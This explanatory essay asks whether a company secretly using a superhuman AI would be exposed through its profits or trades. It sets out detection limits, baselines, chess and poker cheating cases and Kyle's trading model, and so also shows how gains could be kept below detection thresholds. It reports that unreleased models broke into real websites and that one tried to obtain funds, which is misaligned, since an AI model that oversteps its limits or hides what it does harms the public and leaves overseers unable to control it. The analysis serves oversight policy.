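# Whether using a secret superhuman AI would expose it through a company's results

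## The argument that using a secret AI would expose it

AI companies usually test a new model and use it in their own work for some time before they offer it to customers, and they never offer some models at all. An *unreleased model* is one that a company has, and may be using, but does not offer to the public. *Internal deployment* is a company's use of a model, released or not, for its own work. These practices allow a company to have a *hidden capability*, which is something its AI can do that people outside the company don't know about.

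The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the leading AI companies are within a few months of one another, but that once AI greatly speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months could become a far larger lead in capability. Cotra worries that the company in front could then keep its best AI to itself and use it to build things that neither governments nor rivals could match. Cotra suggests requiring AI companies to let anyone buy access to any model they use internally, with a third party checking that they comply.

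One reply to this worry, if it is correct, makes such a rule much less pressing. If the company uses its secret AI to trade, make discoveries or build products, its results will look too good for any ordinary explanation, and outsiders will work out that it has something it has not told them about. The company could keep the secret by leaving the AI unused, but then it would gain nothing from an expensive system. On this view, nobody can abuse a secret AI for long, because the abuse would expose it.

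The argument is valid, so any flaw must be in its two premises, that using the AI exposes it and that an unused AI gives its owner nothing. The second premise is less obvious than it sounds, because people do pay for things they hope never to use, and an owner practising *idle concealment* (keeping a capability secret without using it for anything) can still choose to use it later. The first premise is an empirical claim that leaves out when the exposure happens. The dilemma protects people only if exposure comes early enough to matter, since a company that outsiders find out after ten years has already had ten years of profits.

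### Four steps from use to exposure

"Using it exposes it" packs four separate events into one verb.

1. The use produces an *output*, which is anything the company does that outsiders can observe, such as revenue, trades, products, papers and patents.
2. The output departs from the *baseline*, the result an observer would expect from the company if it had no hidden capability. If the gap is too wide for ordinary chance to explain, the output is an *anomaly*.
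3. Somebody makes the *attribution*, the step from noticing the anomaly to concluding that a hidden AI caused it.
4. Somebody able to respond learns of this and responds in time.

A hypothetical company, Tarn, shows how the chain can break at each point. Tarn sells warehouse software and has secretly trained an AI that outdoes human experts at most office work. When its directors ask the AI whether to buy a smaller firm, the AI finds a shortfall in the firm's accounts. Tarn decides against the purchase and saves a great deal of money, but outsiders see nothing because a purchase that never happens is not an output. Tarn then sets the AI to work on its code, and profit rises 12% in a year. This is an output but not an anomaly, because competitors' profits rise by between 5% and 20%. The following year Tarn's profit doubles, and analysts notice the anomaly but attribute it to the new head of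 sales. A former engineer later tells a newspaper about the AI, but by then Tarn has used the money to buy its largest competitor, and no regulator has grounds to undo the sale.

Tarn was careful, and lucky with its head of sales. If it had brought out ten excellent products in a year with forty staff, somebody would have asked questions within months. So the argument has force against uses that are large, fast and visible, but it needs all four steps to hold. If each step had an 80% chance of following from the one before, the chance of exposure in time would be only 41% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The 80% is illustrative, and the true figures must differ a great deal from one use to another. For example, an order on a stock exchange always leaves a record with somebody, while good advice to a chief executive may leave none.

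The four steps cover only discovery by inference, in which outsiders reason backwards from a company's results to their cause. Secrets can also come out because employees talk, companies disclose them, or an AI does something that prompts an investigation. These routes don't depend on an anomaly in the company's results, and in late 2026 they account for much of what the public knows.

### The observers and what they normally see

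Investors see accounts, forecasts and whatever managers tell them in meetings. They care a great deal about unexpected results, but they have only a very loose idea of what to expect from an AI company. Before Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, listed its shares in 2026, Lü Qian (2026), in *国产模型紧追，Anthropic IPO前“自曝”新模型与安全事故*, relayed market reports that put its second-quarter revenue above $11.5 billion. Revenue had been $787 million in the same quarter a year earlier and $4.73 billion in the first quarter of 2026. When revenue more than doubles in three months, an extra $500 million from an undisclosed source would be about 4% of the total, and analysts would probably miss it. Investors were not looking for it either. By the same account, they pressed questions about competition from Chinese open models, the company's quarrels with the US government, and the fall in SpaceX's share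 price after its own listing.

Customers see the quality, delivery speed and price of the products they buy. Most do not look closely at even the best model on sale. Lü cited spending data from the payments company Ramp in which 43.5% of US businesses paid for Anthropic's models, but Fable 5, the most advanced of those on general sale, accounted for only 11.4% of spending on them. A customer who uses a cheaper model for routine work has little basis for guessing the strength of a model that is not for sale.

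Rivals see released products, prices, papers and job advertisements, and they hire one another's staff. They are probably the best of all the observers at attribution, since they have unreleased models of their own and know roughly what the state of the art allows. Market regulators have a much narrower but very detailed view. They can obtain records of who traded what and when, and they read company filings. But they look for insider dealing, manipulation and false accounts, and a trader who is simply very good at forecasting commits none of these.

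Journalists mostly see what people show them. Their advantage is that an insider can tell them a secret AI is behind a company's results, even if no one has noticed anything unusual in those results.

Governments can ask questions that nobody else can, and some agencies can compel answers, but they do not always get full ones. After Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real websites during tests, a US congressman demanded details. A follow-up letter from the Office of Representative Casar lists what the company had still not fully answered, including which models and periods its review of 141,006 test runs covered, how one model had tried to obtain funds, and how close it came to succeeding. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary from August 2026, Anthropic had not noticed the break-ins until events at OpenAI prompted it to search its old records.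 If a company can fail to look at evidence of what its own AI did, outsiders who lack the records are unlikely to do better.

More recently, some companies have let outside evaluators examine their AI from the inside. One such evaluator is METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and assesses their risks. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the risk from AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which agreed to take part. Such evaluators don't have to compare a company's results with a baseline and look for anomalies, because they can look at the model itself. However, they may not be free to tell the public what they find.

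### Three different secrets

"A secret AI" can mean that outsiders do not know that a stronger model exists, how strong it is, or what the company uses it for. A company may announce a model but keep its test scores private, or publish the scores but not say what work the model does. The original dilemma concerns an AI whose existence is secret, but in late 2026 a model's existence is often less secret than its strength or uses.

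The clearest case is Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, which disclosed an internal model called Model 2. Anthropic described it as somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5, its strongest released model at the time, and had no plans to release it. The company told Axios that this was routine and that it trains and tests many exploratory models it never means to sell (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026).

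Mills (2026), in *AI employees sound alarm*, an Axios report of 24 November, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than anything they have released, that many employees no longer believe these can be released safely, and that staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Some favour a compromise in which the companies would keep the models but let outsiders benefit through products in science, mathematics and business. The sources are anonymous and some clearly have a side in the debate, so "far more powerful" is a judgement, not a measurement. But the models certainly exist. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years, and an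 unreleased OpenAI model helped to produce solutions to hundreds of other mathematical problems. Unreleased models were also behind the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows that an unreleased AI model can produce results far outside any human baseline. It is weaker support for the dilemma than it first appears, because Anthropic's own mathematician presented the proof as the model's work. The case therefore doesn't test whether outsiders would have traced the result to an AI if the company had wanted to hide the connection.

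The models of late 2026 are also weaker than the one the dilemma imagines. Mills states that they do not yet far surpass human intellect in virtually every field, although recent breakthroughs have shocked researchers. Evidence about them therefore applies to a superhuman AI only by extrapolation. A stronger model could produce larger anomalies, but it could also give its owner better advice on how to avoid them.

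A model's strength is much harder to establish than its existence, even for the company that built it. Anthropic tested Model 2 on CoBench, a set of 449 real problems from its own research and engineering. Lü gives the scores as 62.8% for Model 2, 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for an earlier version, Mythos Preview, and adds that Anthropic would expect at least 85% from a system able to replace its technical staff entirely. On a second, broader index of capability, Model 2 led Mythos 5 by only about 1.5 points, with a wide margin of error. Mowshowitz calculated that 1.5 points amounts to about a month of normal progress, but he guessed that the index understated the model and presumed that, for Anthropic's internal purposes, Model 2 was several releases ahead. These estimates differ widely, though both draw on figures that Anthropic published. In a passage that Axios quoted, Anthropic said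 it was "less confident in this assessment than we were in prior risk reports" because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

One warning threshold in Anthropic's safety policy is the point at which AI doubles the pace of AI progress compared with what people would manage without it. Anthropic judged that its models had not reached this threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. The reviewers had seen a private version of the report and much other unpublished data. If people with that much access can disagree with the company about how capable its models are, an analyst reading quarterly accounts has little hope of working it out.

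Of the three secrets, use is the best kept. Anthropic has said that its staff use Mythos 5 and Model 2 "heavily" for coding, for tasks the models carry out as agents, and for generating data, but it has disclosed little detail beyond these broad categories. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), evaluators with high access studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that there were redactions, but readers cannot check most of the reasoning. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked under tighter terms for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They had only the company's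 internal report to work from, and their agreement let Anthropic veto publication, though it did not use the veto or redact anything.

This openness rests largely on the company's own rules. Anthropic (2026) publishes its risk reports under its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary document that it rewrote completely in February 2026 and had amended three times by the end of May. Under the policy, it publishes a risk report every three to six months, as it explained in the first one. It publishes a "system card" describing a model's abilities only when it releases the model, so a model that stays internal may never get one.

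Public knowledge that strong unreleased models exist has two opposing effects on the dilemma. It makes a startling result easier to attribute to a secret AI, because observers already know the company has one. But it also raises expectations. A result that would have been inexplicable from a software company in 2020 is roughly what people expect from an AI company in late 2026. Tarn would no longer need its head of sales to explain its results. It could truthfully say that it uses AI and leave out how good the AI is.

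### How long companies keep a capability to themselves

The best-known estimate of the delay comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (AI Futures Project, 2025), he guessed that a frontier capability typically exists for about three to nine months before its developer announces it to the public. He did not base the guess on a data set, and it describes the industry as it was then.

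Kokotajlo expected the delay to grow for AGI, by which he meant an AI at least as good as the best human experts at every cognitive task. Company leaders would fear a public backlash and worry that news of success would spur rivals to race harder. Privately, they might also fear being shut down. Secrecy would also get easier as companies improved their security, split staff into isolated teams and needed fewer people once AI did more of the research. His precedent was the Manhattan Project, the US programme that built the first atomic bombs. Its leaders hid it from Congress, partly because they thought Congress might cut off the money, but failed to hide it from the Soviet Union. As an exception, he thought companies would be unable to keep AGI secret if it needed training that is hard to conceal, such as continuous learning from millions of customers.

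Part of Kokotajlo's forecast concerns the last of the four steps, a timely response. He expected the leaders of a secret project to bring in the White House early, because a president who was already a partner would treat a later whistleblower as a traitor. If so, the president, who has the most power to respond, might know about the project and choose not to act.

Events since then fit the forecast only in part. Anthropic disclosed Model 2 although it was not about to sell it. Lü suggests a motive missing from Kokotajlo's list, which is that a company warning about a powerful internal model shortly before a stock-market listing also shows investors that it is still at the frontier. The redactions in METR's assessment, however, fit Kokotajlo's point about rivals almost exactly. His range of three to nine months also measures the wait for an announcement, which may now reveal little more than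 that a model exists. Even taken at face value, the range would give investors only one to three sets of accounts in which to spot something odd, because listed American companies report their results quarterly.

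## How an unusual result gets noticed, and how long that takes

A small extra profit is hard to tell from an ordinary good quarter. If it continues, it gets easier to see, because good and bad luck tend to cancel out over time while the extra profit adds up. This roughly limits how much a company can gain from a secret AI before its accounts look odd.

### The square-root limit

Suppose a secret AI adds an average of *m* to a company's profit in each period. Without the AI, profit would vary by chance around the baseline with a standard deviation of *s*, a measure of the typical size of the swings. After *n* periods the AI has added *mn*. If luck in one period has no bearing on luck in the next, the swings partly cancel, and the standard deviation of the total is only *s*√*n*. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the z-score, the number of standard deviations by which the total exceeds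 the baseline:

z-score = *mn* / (*s*√*n*) = *m*√*n* / *s*

Suppose a company's results have a standard deviation of *s* per period, and the AI adds an average excess of *m* per period. An observer who reacts at *z* standard deviations will notice the excess once *m*√*n* reaches *zs*, where *n* is the number of periods observed. To go unnoticed for *n* periods, the company must keep the excess below about *zs*/√*n* per period, or *zs*√*n* in total.

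Take a large company whose profit varies by $1 billion a quarter, and an observer who reacts at three standard deviations.

| Quarters | Largest unnoticed excess per quarter | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3 billion | $3 billion |
| 4 | $1.5 billion | $6 billion |
| 16 | $0.75 billion | $12 billion |
| 64 | $0.375 billion | $24 billion |

Waiting four times as long only doubles the total. The total never stops growing, so a secret AI could still be useful, but very large gains would take a very long time. At this rate the company would need nearly 280 years to take $100 billion. The limit also scales with *s*, so a company with steady profits can hide much less than one with erratic profits.

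A company at the limit has about an even chance of being detected. In the four-quarter case, bad luck might hide $6 billion, while a company that took only $2 billion would still have about a 2% chance of crossing the limit through good luck. The formula also assumes that each quarter's luck is independent. In practice, one big contract can raise profits for two years, so good and bad quarters cancel out less than the formula assumes, and the observer has to wait longer.

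### When the observer does not know the baseline

Unlike the observer considered so far, a real outsider doesn't know exactly what the company would have earned without the AI and has to estimate it, often from the company's past results. An estimate based on *k* earlier periods is affected by luck in those periods, so the uncertainty in a before-and-after comparison never falls below *s*/√*k*, however long the AI runs. In the example above, with one year of results from before the AI, an excess of less than $1.5 billion a quarter might never stand out. If a company had the AI from its first day, there are no earlier results to compare against, and the excess is part of its baseline.

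Comparison with similar companies can help outsiders estimate what a company should earn, but it also introduces errors, especially for AI companies, whose revenue can double within months. Suppose outsiders know that their estimate could be off by $500 million a quarter. They then have to disregard an excess of that size every quarter, on top of the allowance for luck. This raises the total that could go unnoticed from $12 billion to $20 billion over 16 quarters, and from $24 billion to $56 billion over 64. The allowance for luck grows with the square root of time, but the allowance for a wrong estimate grows in proportion to time and eventually becomes the larger of the two. The square-root limit is therefore reliable only to the extent that outsiders know what the company should earn.

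Chess has had similar trouble with baselines. Players sometimes cheat by secretly consulting an engine, a program that plays better than any human. During the 2006 world championship, Veselin Topalov's team accused Vladimir Kramnik of doing this, and more than 80% of Kramnik's moves in one game matched the best engine of the time. ChessBase's *Is Hans Niemann cheating?* reports that Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, confirmed the figure but rejected the accusation, because many of the moves were more or less forced and the rate of agreement without them was normal.

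Baselines can also go out of date. Official chess ratings froze during the pandemic while many young players kept improving. In *Cheating Detection and Player Estimation*, Regan (2024) described estimating these players' true strength as his main scientific task since then. A test that relied on the frozen ratings would have treated ordinary improvement as a sign of cheating.

### Sudden leaps and false alarms

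An observer has to check both single quarters and running totals, because a one-time jump and a steady gain show up in different places. If the company earns an extra $3 billion in one quarter and nothing extra afterwards, that quarter's result is three standard deviations above the baseline, but the 16-quarter total is only 0.75 above. If it earns an extra $0.75 billion every quarter, each result is only 0.75 standard deviations above the baseline, but the 16-quarter total is three above. Observers can notice some jumps without this arithmetic. They would judge a proof of a famous conjecture by what any person or known machine could have done, so one example can be enough.

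Each extra check or company adds another chance of a false alarm. Regan (2013), in *Littlewood's Law*, calculated how often false alarms would occur in chess, where about 1,000 tournament performances a week could be tested. The odds against an honest player reaching a z-score of 3.1 are about 1,000 to 1, so about one should reach it each week. A score of 4 should occur by chance about every seven months, and a score of 5 about once in 60 years. Regan proposed 5 as the standard for acting on statistics alone, and argued that officials must ignore a lone score near 3 unless something other than the player's results had drawn attention to the player.

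A regulator checking the quarterly profits of 5,000 companies would face the same problem, with 20,000 results a year. If profits followed a bell curve, a threshold of 3 would give about 27 false alarms a year, a threshold of 4 about one every 19 months, and a threshold of 5 fewer than one a century. Real profits have more extreme values than a bell curve, so there would be more false alarms than this. Raising the threshold from 3 to 5 would reduce false alarms, but it would also let every company take two-thirds more before anyone reacts, which is $10 billion instead of $6 billion in the first year of the earlier example. A given excess would also take nearly three times as long to notice. An observer who already suspects one particular company can use a lower threshold, because checking fewer results produces fewer false alarms.

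Repeated checks on the same company cause false alarms too, but a running score can limit them. *Chess Signatures of Play* (Turk and Polson, 2026) gives each player a score that starts at 1. Each game multiplies the score by more than 1 if it looks unlike the player's honest play, and usually by less than 1 if it looks ordinary. The test flags the player when the score reaches 100. If the baseline for honest play is right, an honest player has at most a 1% chance of ever being flagged, however many games the test covers.

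### From an anomaly to its cause

An observer who finds an unusual result still has to work out what caused it. Under Bayes' rule, the observer multiplies how common each possible cause is by how often it would produce such a result, then compares the products.

A dispute between two grandmasters shows why it matters how common cheating is. In November 2023 Vladimir Kramnik publicly questioned a run in which Hikaru Nakamura scored 45.5 points in 46 fast online games. *Kramnik vs Nakamura* (Maharaj, Polson and Sokolov, 2024) estimated from the players' ratings that Nakamura had an 89% chance of winning each game, and so a 2.9% chance of winning 45 of the 46. It used the former world champion Viswanathan Anand's guess that one online player in 10,000 cheats, and assumed that a cheat would be certain to produce such a run. Among 10,000 players of Nakamura's strength, one cheat and about 286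 honest players would then have had it. That made Nakamura 99.65% likely to be innocent, or 93.5% if one player in 500 cheats. Kramnik mistook the small chance that an honest player would have such a run for the chance that a player with such a run was honest.

Nakamura's defence was that Kramnik had picked 46 games out of more than 3,500. Maharaj and colleagues dismissed this, arguing that how someone selects data does not change what the data show. The defence seems better than they allow, because anyone who searches a long record for something remarkable will probably find it. A record of 3,500 games contains 76 separate runs of 46, and against opponents of the same strength there is roughly a 90% chance that at least one would be as good as the run Kramnik picked.

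With companies, there are more possible causes to consider. The invented figures below illustrate the calculation for 10,000 companies, one of which reports a jump in profit of four standard deviations.

| Cause | Companies affected | Chance of such a jump | Expected jumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisition of another business | 200 | 20% | 40 |
| Exceptional product or staff | 500 | 5% | 25 |
| Fraudulent accounts | 100 | 10% | 10 |
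| Luck alone | 9,199 | 1 in 31,574 | 0.3 |
| Hidden AI | 1 | 90% | 0.9 |

The high z-score rules out luck but very little else. Hidden AI accounts for only 0.9 of about 76 expected jumps, or 1.2%. Company filings would reveal an acquisition, and ruling that out raises the figure to 2.5%. If auditors also rule out fraud, it reaches 3.4%. Talent accounts for almost all the remaining jumps, and it is also how most people explained the Medallion fund's extraordinary trading returns.

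To become more confident, the observer needs evidence that distinguishes a hidden AI from a good team. Suppose an engineer at the company describes the AI to a journalist, and such a story is 100 times as likely if the AI exists as if it doesn't. The probability then rises from 3.4% to 78%. A jump too large for any human team would have a similar effect, because it would almost rule out talent as the explanation. For a leading AI company already known to have strong unreleased models, the starting probability would be much higher than one in 10,000. The harder question there would be whether the jump came from an unusually strong model or an ordinary good one.

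### The account that could see every card

In 2007 a cheat with access to the software of the online poker site Absolute Poker could secretly see opponents' face-down cards, which is about as large an advantage as the game allows. According to Pajich, in *KGC Fines Absolute Poker $500,000*, the site's regulator found that the cheating began on 14 August and lasted about six weeks.

The first victims blamed luck. HeraldNet's *Cheating plagues online gambling sites* (2008), a reprinted investigation by *The Washington Post* and CBS's *60 Minutes*, describes how the professional player Todd Witteles lost $15,000 to an account called Greycat. Witteles thought Greycat was a bad player on a lucky run, and said the cheat might have gone unnoticed if the wins hadn't come with taunts. In September an account called Potripper won $428,520 in a tournament, winning all 20 hands of the final against Marco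 Johnson. Johnson also shrugged off his loss, until people who had watched online insisted that something was wrong.

Card Player's *Possible Absolute Poker Security Breach Investigated* described the Potripper account as winning the most and losing the least possible in every recorded hand. Players who analysed the hands concluded that the suspect accounts could see their opponents' cards. This was a strong case for cheating, but it did not show how it was done. Freakonomics' *The Absolute Poker Cheating Scandal Blown Wide Open* recalled that the play had looked very suspicious but that there was not quite a "smoking gun". Absolute Poker stated that nobody could possibly see hidden cards.

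Johnson had asked for a record of the final, but the company sent a spreadsheet of more than 65,000 lines that included every player's hidden cards and the internet addresses of players and spectators. Freakonomics suspected that a whistleblower had sent it on purpose. The file showed that a spectator had joined Potripper's table after the second hand and stayed. Potripper had folded the first two hands, but for the next 20 minutes did not fold before the shared cards appeared, until a hand in which another player held a pair of kings. The spectator's account was among the site's oldest, and players traced it to the company's own network. Together, these details explained how Potripper could have known the other players' cards, which a win rate could not have shown.

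The company then admitted a breach, and on 21 October it began refunding $1.6 million to the victims. The refunds began about ten weeks after the first cheating. Pajich reports that the regulator fined the company $500,000 and found that it had tried to cover up the cheating.

At Absolute Poker's sister site, UltimateBet, cheats with the same advantage lasted about four years and took more than $20 million. They took money at a little over a third of the weekly rate at Absolute Poker but ended up with over twelve times as much. Winning more slowly was probably not the only reason they lasted so long. HeraldNet reports that they used as many as 88 screen names, and that the site scrutinized their accounts less because its previous owners had marked them as VIPs. One player calculated that a suspect account's win rate was about as likely as winning a lottery jackpot three days running. The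 company later agreed that the figures, which were in its own records, should have prompted an investigation.

### Measuring secret help in chess

Detection is easier to measure in chess, because testers can compare every move with a known standard. Regan's method treats a set of positions from a player's games as a multiple-choice exam. According to Goldowsky's *How to Catch a Chess Cheater*, Regan prefers at least 200 positions but can work with as few as 20. An engine evaluates every legal move, and a statistical model uses the evaluations to estimate the probability that a player with a given rating would choose each one. Adding up the probabilities for the engine's highest-scored move in each position gives the number of times an honest player with that rating would be expected to match the engine.

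If a player has a 50% chance of matching the engine in each of 200 positions, the expected number of matches is 100, with a standard deviation of about 7. A player who matches it 130 times has a z-score of 4.2. Regan (2022), in *Statistical Chess Cheating Detection*, lowers such scores by 10–15% because successive moves can belong to one plan and are not fully independent. This player's adjusted score would be about 3.7.

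The model also adjusts for how easy the positions were. When Hans Niemann beat the world's top-rated player, Magnus Carlsen, in 2022, Carlsen suspected him of cheating. Regan told The Spectrum that Niemann had matched the engine on 71% of moves in the test, about 10 points above the usual rate for a player of Carlsen's level. But the game had been easy to play, and the model had projected a 69% match.

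Even a very high score needs support. In Regan's worked example, an honest player reaches a z-score of 4 about once in 30,000 performances. If one player in 10,000 cheats in face-to-face games, the odds of cheating are only about 3 to 1, too weak for a conviction. For online games, where Regan put the rate of cheating at one in 50 to one in 100, the same score gives odds of at least 300 to 1. Physical evidence can make up for weaker statistics. According to Regan, the international chess federation, FIDE, accepts a score of 2.5 when there is evidence from the playing site. The Bulgarian player Borislav Ivanov had a score of 5.09 and refused to let officials inspect his shoes, and Goldowsky says the two together persuaded the Bulgarian federation to suspend him.

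Anand estimated that a single yes-or-no answer from a chess engine per game, about whether a sacrifice works, could be worth 150 rating points. Under the standard rating formula, that would raise a player's average score against an equal opponent from 0.50 to about 0.70, counting a win as 1 and a draw as 0.5. Regan thought the estimate reliable and called an isolated move "almost uncatchable" by his regular methods.

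In *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, Keren (2026) measured how much White gains when a full-strength chess engine chooses a few of its moves. Two copies of an engine set to the level of an average club player played a million games under each policy for when the stronger engine would step in. One engine move at a well-chosen point raised White's average score from 0.51 to 0.71, and two raised it to 0.82, while five at random points raised it only to 0.585. People are worse than engines at turning an advantage into a win, so Keren estimates a lower score of 0.63 for human players with one assisted move.

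Real cheats may gain even less. The economist and grandmaster David Smerdon ran a tournament in which he secretly gave some players engine moves at critical moments. Pedro Pinhata reports in *People Overestimate Their Ability To Catch Cheaters, Chess Grandmaster And Researcher Reveals* that the cheats played worse on their other moves because they felt distracted and guilty. People at a company that consults its own AI have no reason to feel this way.

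The tests work well only when a player gets far more help than that. Turk and Polson simulated matches of 40 games, with 40 analysed moves per game, and varied how many of those moves came from an engine. Their test considers both how many accurate moves there are and when they occur.

| Assisted moves per game, out of 40 | Chance of detection over 40 games |
|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | almost none |
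| 8 | 15% |
| 12 | 79% |
| 20 | 100% |

These players are simulated, and the test has not yet been tried on real cheats. The two studies also use different settings, so their numbers do not combine exactly, but the gap is wide. One or two assisted moves can change the result of a game, while five per game leave almost no trace in the quality of play over 40 games. Better results would eventually raise the player's rating, which Regan's test uses as its baseline. If the cheating went on long enough, part of the gain would be included in that baseline.

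Human judgement does not reliably detect cheating at chess. In Smerdon's tournament, where players could stake points on accusing one another, 69% of the accusations were right. More than 4,000 people then took an online test in which they studied seven games and said whether someone had cheated. They were right about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Pinhata reports that the number of engine moves had no effect on how suspicious the tournament players became. The best predictor of an accusation was how many blunders the accuser had made. If business rivals behave similarly, they will suspect a secret AI most when they themselves are doing badly, whatever the company's results.

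### Why a company is harder to police than a game

Chess and poker meet almost all the assumptions behind the square-root limit. The rules stay the same, and every move or card is recorded. A chess player makes dozens of decisions in a single game, and ratings provide a baseline that researchers have checked against millions of moves. Regan likes to have 200 positions for one test. A company that reports quarterly would take 50 years to publish that many results, and its line of business would probably change in that time.

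Company accounts also combine thousands of decisions into a few totals and leave out the alternatives that managers rejected. Nobody can say with confidence what the best decision would have been. Chess investigators can tell which move was best because they have engines at least as good as the one the cheat used. Outsiders have no copy of a company's secret AI, so they cannot check whether its managers keep choosing what the AI would recommend.

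Chess rules also forbid players from using an engine during a game, and tournament officials must act on good evidence that someone has. Using an AI to run a business, by contrast, is legal and, by late 2026, ordinary. Even a perfect statistical test would show only that the company was making better decisions than expected, which its shareholders would welcome.

Some business activities are more like games than others. Turk and Polson suggest that their method would suit any activity that produces a sequence of tasks with measures of difficulty and performance, such as the work of a trading desk. A trader makes many separate decisions, each with a price, a time and a measurable profit or loss.

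## Trading profits

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, expects an AI company to use a secret superhuman AI for trading first, even though a trading desk's results are so measurable that it might seem a bad place to use one. gentic.news' *Wharton Professor Argues First AGI Would Be Kept Secret for Financial Market* (2026) quotes a post in which he called financial markets the easiest way to make money fast from such an AI, "almost by definition". The first lab to build one would therefore "almost certainly keep it quiet for as long as they could". He thinks this beats "charging for API access", which means charging software developers to use the model.

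Trading is an attractive use of a secret AI because it needs no product, factory or sales staff. A trade can pay off within a day, while a new drug can take ten years to reach patients, and the gain arrives as cash that the company can spend on more computing power. Trading also draws less attention than launching a product, because the other people in a market usually don't know whose order they have filled.

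Mollick has also suggested that the secret would get out through the market. In a September 2024 remark quoted by Coinlive, he said traders would be the first to know about AGI, because their good strategies would suddenly stop working. The two remarks are compatible, since traders can lose money for a long time before they find out who is taking it. How fast they lose it depends on how much even a perfect forecaster can take from a market.

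### What a perfect forecaster can earn

The standard model of this problem comes from the economist Albert Kyle's *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (1985), which describes a market with three kinds of participants. An informed trader knows what a share will turn out to be worth. Uninformed traders buy and sell at random, for reasons unrelated to the share's value, such as needing cash. A market maker is a dealer who trades with everyone and sets the price. The arithmetic is the same whether the informed trader is a director with a tip or an AI that is very good at forecasting.

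One round of trading goes like this:

1. Everyone expects the share to be worth *p₀*. Its true value *v* varies around *p₀* with a standard deviation of σᵥ, and only the informed trader learns what *v* is.
2. The informed trader orders *x* shares. At the same moment the uninformed traders order *u* shares between them, a random number with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σᵤ. Negative numbers mean selling.
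3. The market maker sees only the total, *x* + *u*, and sets the price *p* at the share's expected value given that total.
4. The true value comes out, and the informed trader has made (*v* − *p*)*x*.

The market maker cannot tell whether a large total comes from an informed trader or from chance. Kyle called the random orders "camouflage". To protect itself, the market maker raises the price by a small amount λ for every share of net buying, so that *p* = *p₀* + λ(*x* + *u*). This produces *price impact*, the movement of a market price against a trader caused by the trader's own orders.

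The informed trader expects the random orders to average zero, so the expected profit is (*v* − *p₀* − λ*x*)*x*. A larger order earns a profit on more shares but a smaller profit on each, so the best order is *x* = (*v* − *p₀*)/2λ, half the order that would push the price to the true value.

The market maker knows that an informed trader will behave this way, and chooses the λ that makes the price correct on average. Only one pair of rules satisfies both sides:

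*x* = (*v* − *p₀*) × σᵤ/σᵥ

λ = σᵥ/2σᵤ

The order is therefore proportional to the gap between the value the informed trader knows and the value everyone else expects. The expected profit, averaged over all the share's possible values, is ½σᵥσᵤ, or half the standard deviation of the value times the standard deviation of the uninformed orders. The price reveals half of the private information, in that the variance of the share's value halves once people have seen the price.

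Suppose everyone expects a share to be worth $50, with a standard deviation of $2, and uninformed orders for it have a standard deviation of 1 million shares. The price then rises by $1 for every million shares of net buying. An AI learns that the share is really worth $53.

| Shares bought | Expected price | Profit per share | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $51.00 | $2.00 | $2.00 million |
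| 1.5 million | $51.50 | $1.50 | $2.25 million |
| 2 million | $52.00 | $1.00 | $2.00 million |
| 3 million | $53.00 | $0 | $0 |

A $3 gap is larger than usual for this share. Over all possible gaps, the AI's expected profit is ½ × $2 × 1 million, or $1 million a round.

More intelligence would not raise that figure, because the AI in the example already knows the answer. The profit is limited by the depth of the market, which is the number of shares someone can buy before the price moves by a dollar. Depth comes from the uninformed traders. If they traded twice as much, the informed trader could trade twice as much at the same prices and earn twice the profit.

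The formula also allows a comparison between a perfect forecaster and a good one. Suppose a hedge fund is the only informed trader, and its forecasts have a correlation of 0.25 with the share's true value. The standard deviation of its forecasts is $0.50, compared with $2 for a perfect forecaster, and it can expect to make $250,000 a round. A perfect forecaster would make four times as much, which is a large but limited profit.

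An AI could trade in many markets. If 4,000 shares like this one each offered four such chances a year, the total would be $16 billion. These numbers are invented, and real companies vary greatly in size, but the example suggests that a secret AI would make large sums from many moderate gains rather than a few huge ones.

In Kyle's version with many rounds, the informed trader spreads the orders out, so the information enters the price gradually. As the gaps between rounds shrink towards zero, the price reflects all of the information by the end of trading. Everyone else can then see that the share is worth $53, but they cannot tell from the price whether a director, a hedge fund or an AI knew it first. Brokers and regulators can find out who placed an order, but they must still work out why it was such a good one.

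### The Medallion fund

Outsiders have had this problem for decades with the best-known trading record, that of the Medallion fund. Renaissance Technologies, a firm founded by the mathematician Jim Simons, runs the fund almost entirely for its own employees. CXO Advisory, summarizing a 2019 paper by the finance professor Bradford Cornell, gives the fund's compound return from 1988 to 2018 as 63.3% a year before fees, which would have turned $100 into $398.7 million.

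Whyte (2020) reports in *Famed Medallion Fund “Stretches... Explanation to the Limit,” Professor Claims* that the fund had no losing year before fees in those 31 years. The same $100 would have grown to $1,910 in the US stock market. Cornell also imagined an investor who knew in advance each month whether shares would beat government bills and always held the better of the two. That investor would have ended up with $331,288, less than a thousandth of the Medallion figure.

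An investor who could see the fund's yearly results would have noticed in less than 31 years. Its return before fees averaged 66.1% a year, with a standard deviation of 31.7%. Against the stock market's return of about 10% a year, the square-root rule gives a z-score of 3 after about three years and 5 after about eight.

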